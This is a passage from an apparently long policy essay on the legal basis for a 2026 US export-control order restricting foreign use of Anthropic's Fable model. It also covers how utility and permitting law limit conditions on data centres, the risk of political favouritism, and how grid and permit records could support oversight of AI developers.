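The central question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or source code, and BIS has long treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover. The government could reply that a foreign company can collect enough answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. But engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, and the rules still don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

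Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That could justify blocking those answers, but a ban on all foreign use would make sense only if the company's filters didn't work. He also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if everyone had agreed that existing law covered it.

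Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls. Anthropic objected publicly but complied. A company losing sales every day can usually negotiate faster than it can get a court ruling, so a legally doubtful order can still achieve its purpose.

The effects went beyond Anthropic. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reports that OpenAI also appeared to be providing GPT-5.6 to only a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, concludes that the government's framework for reviewing advanced models is now voluntary in name only.

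### What the law allows

Some conditions are hard to impose because a utility normally has to treat similar customers alike. It can charge data centres more if they cost more to serve, or if it risks building lines that they never use. It would struggle to justify a higher price for a company that skips safety tests, because the tests don't affect the cost of supplying electricity. A legislature can change this duty, and those in Britain and British Columbia have let officials put some customers ahead of others.

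Courts may also reject conditions that have too little to do with a permit's purpose. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that a public authority can demand property in return for a building permit only if the demand relates to the project's effects and is roughly proportionate to them. In *Koontz* (2013), it applied the same test to demands for money. A county can therefore ask a data centre to pay for a wider road, but would have trouble defending a demand for a tenth of its compute. Requiring a safety test takes no property, but the county would still need authority under state law to do it.

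British courts are also strict. In a 2019 case, the UK Supreme Court cancelled planning permission for a wind turbine because the council had considered the developer's promise to give part of its revenue to a community fund. Data centre developers that promise general local investment under the British Covenant could lose their permission for the same reason if councils consider the money when deciding whether to grant it. Ministers are probably safer rewarding such promises with a faster grid connection.

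A government has more freedom when it acts as a landlord or issues export licences on national security grounds than when it requires a general permit for AI models, which would need its own legal basis. Just Security, discussing Trump's executive order of 2 June on advanced AI, predicted that courts would immediately block a permitting process without plausible backing in statute. The letter to Anthropic, sent ten days after that order, cited a statute and had its effect before a court could have intervened.

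### Favouritism

An official who can delay one company's product can reward friends and punish critics. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says he did so because the company refused to drop contract terms barring their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Rozenshtein writes that in June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

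The government had a specific report about Fable's safeguards, so none of this proves that the June order was retaliation. But it issued the order in a private letter, without a published standard, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block models that independent assessments find too dangerous, with protections against political favouritism. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how such a law works. Data centre permits also need protections against favouritism, which is harder to hide when there are published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. These safeguards slow decisions, so governments might need an emergency power that expires after a few weeks unless an independent body renews it.

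### Large companies and flight abroad

Permit conditions with a fixed cost favour large companies. If a security programme costs $500 million regardless of a campus's size, it adds less than 2% to the $30 billion cost of a 1 GW campus but a third to the $1.5 billion cost of a 50 MW one. Biden's order tried to limit this by reserving a place for at least one consortium of small or medium-sized organisations, if a qualified one applied, and by asking tenants to share spare compute. Exempting companies below a size threshold would be simpler, but those that planned to grow into rivals of the largest would have to pay the full cost as soon as they crossed it.

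Companies could also respond to strict conditions by building abroad. If delay costs $375 million a month, a condition that costs $1 billion is equivalent to a delay of less than three months. A foreign site that would open six months later isn't a better choice unless it is much cheaper. Costlier conditions would make moving more attractive, but Washington can attach the same terms to licences for chips sent abroad. Those terms would not currently cover chips sent to the UAE by the eight American companies that can receive advanced chips there without a licence.

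Customers can leave more easily than data centres can. An industry source told Axios (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026) that foreign buyers will be less willing to commit to American AI if they think the US government can switch it off. The source speaks for companies that want fewer controls, but the worry is reasonable after June, when users around the world lost access because of a dispute they had no part in.

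### Megawatts and models

A grid operator can see that a campus is drawing 1 GW, but it can't tell from the total whether the chips are training a dangerous model, helping doctors or choosing videos for a social network. If the operator cuts the power, it stops all of these uses.

Anthropic offered Fable through its own services and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To remove the model by cutting electricity, officials would have had to shut down several companies' data centres and everything else running in them. The Commerce Department's letter also affected far more people than necessary, but it left Anthropic's other models available.

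Permits are better suited to conditions about the building, such as its physical security, its owners and who can rent its chips. Rules about what a model may do work better when they apply to its developer. Members of both American parties are working on such rules, as the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) shows. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), one discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow.

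Permits could help a regulator enforce those measures, even though none of them depends on a data centre's land, grid connection or electricity supply. A company might hide a training run from evaluators, but it would have trouble hiding the hundreds of megawatts the run uses, and the regulator could tell where to look from records of grid connections and chip deliveries.
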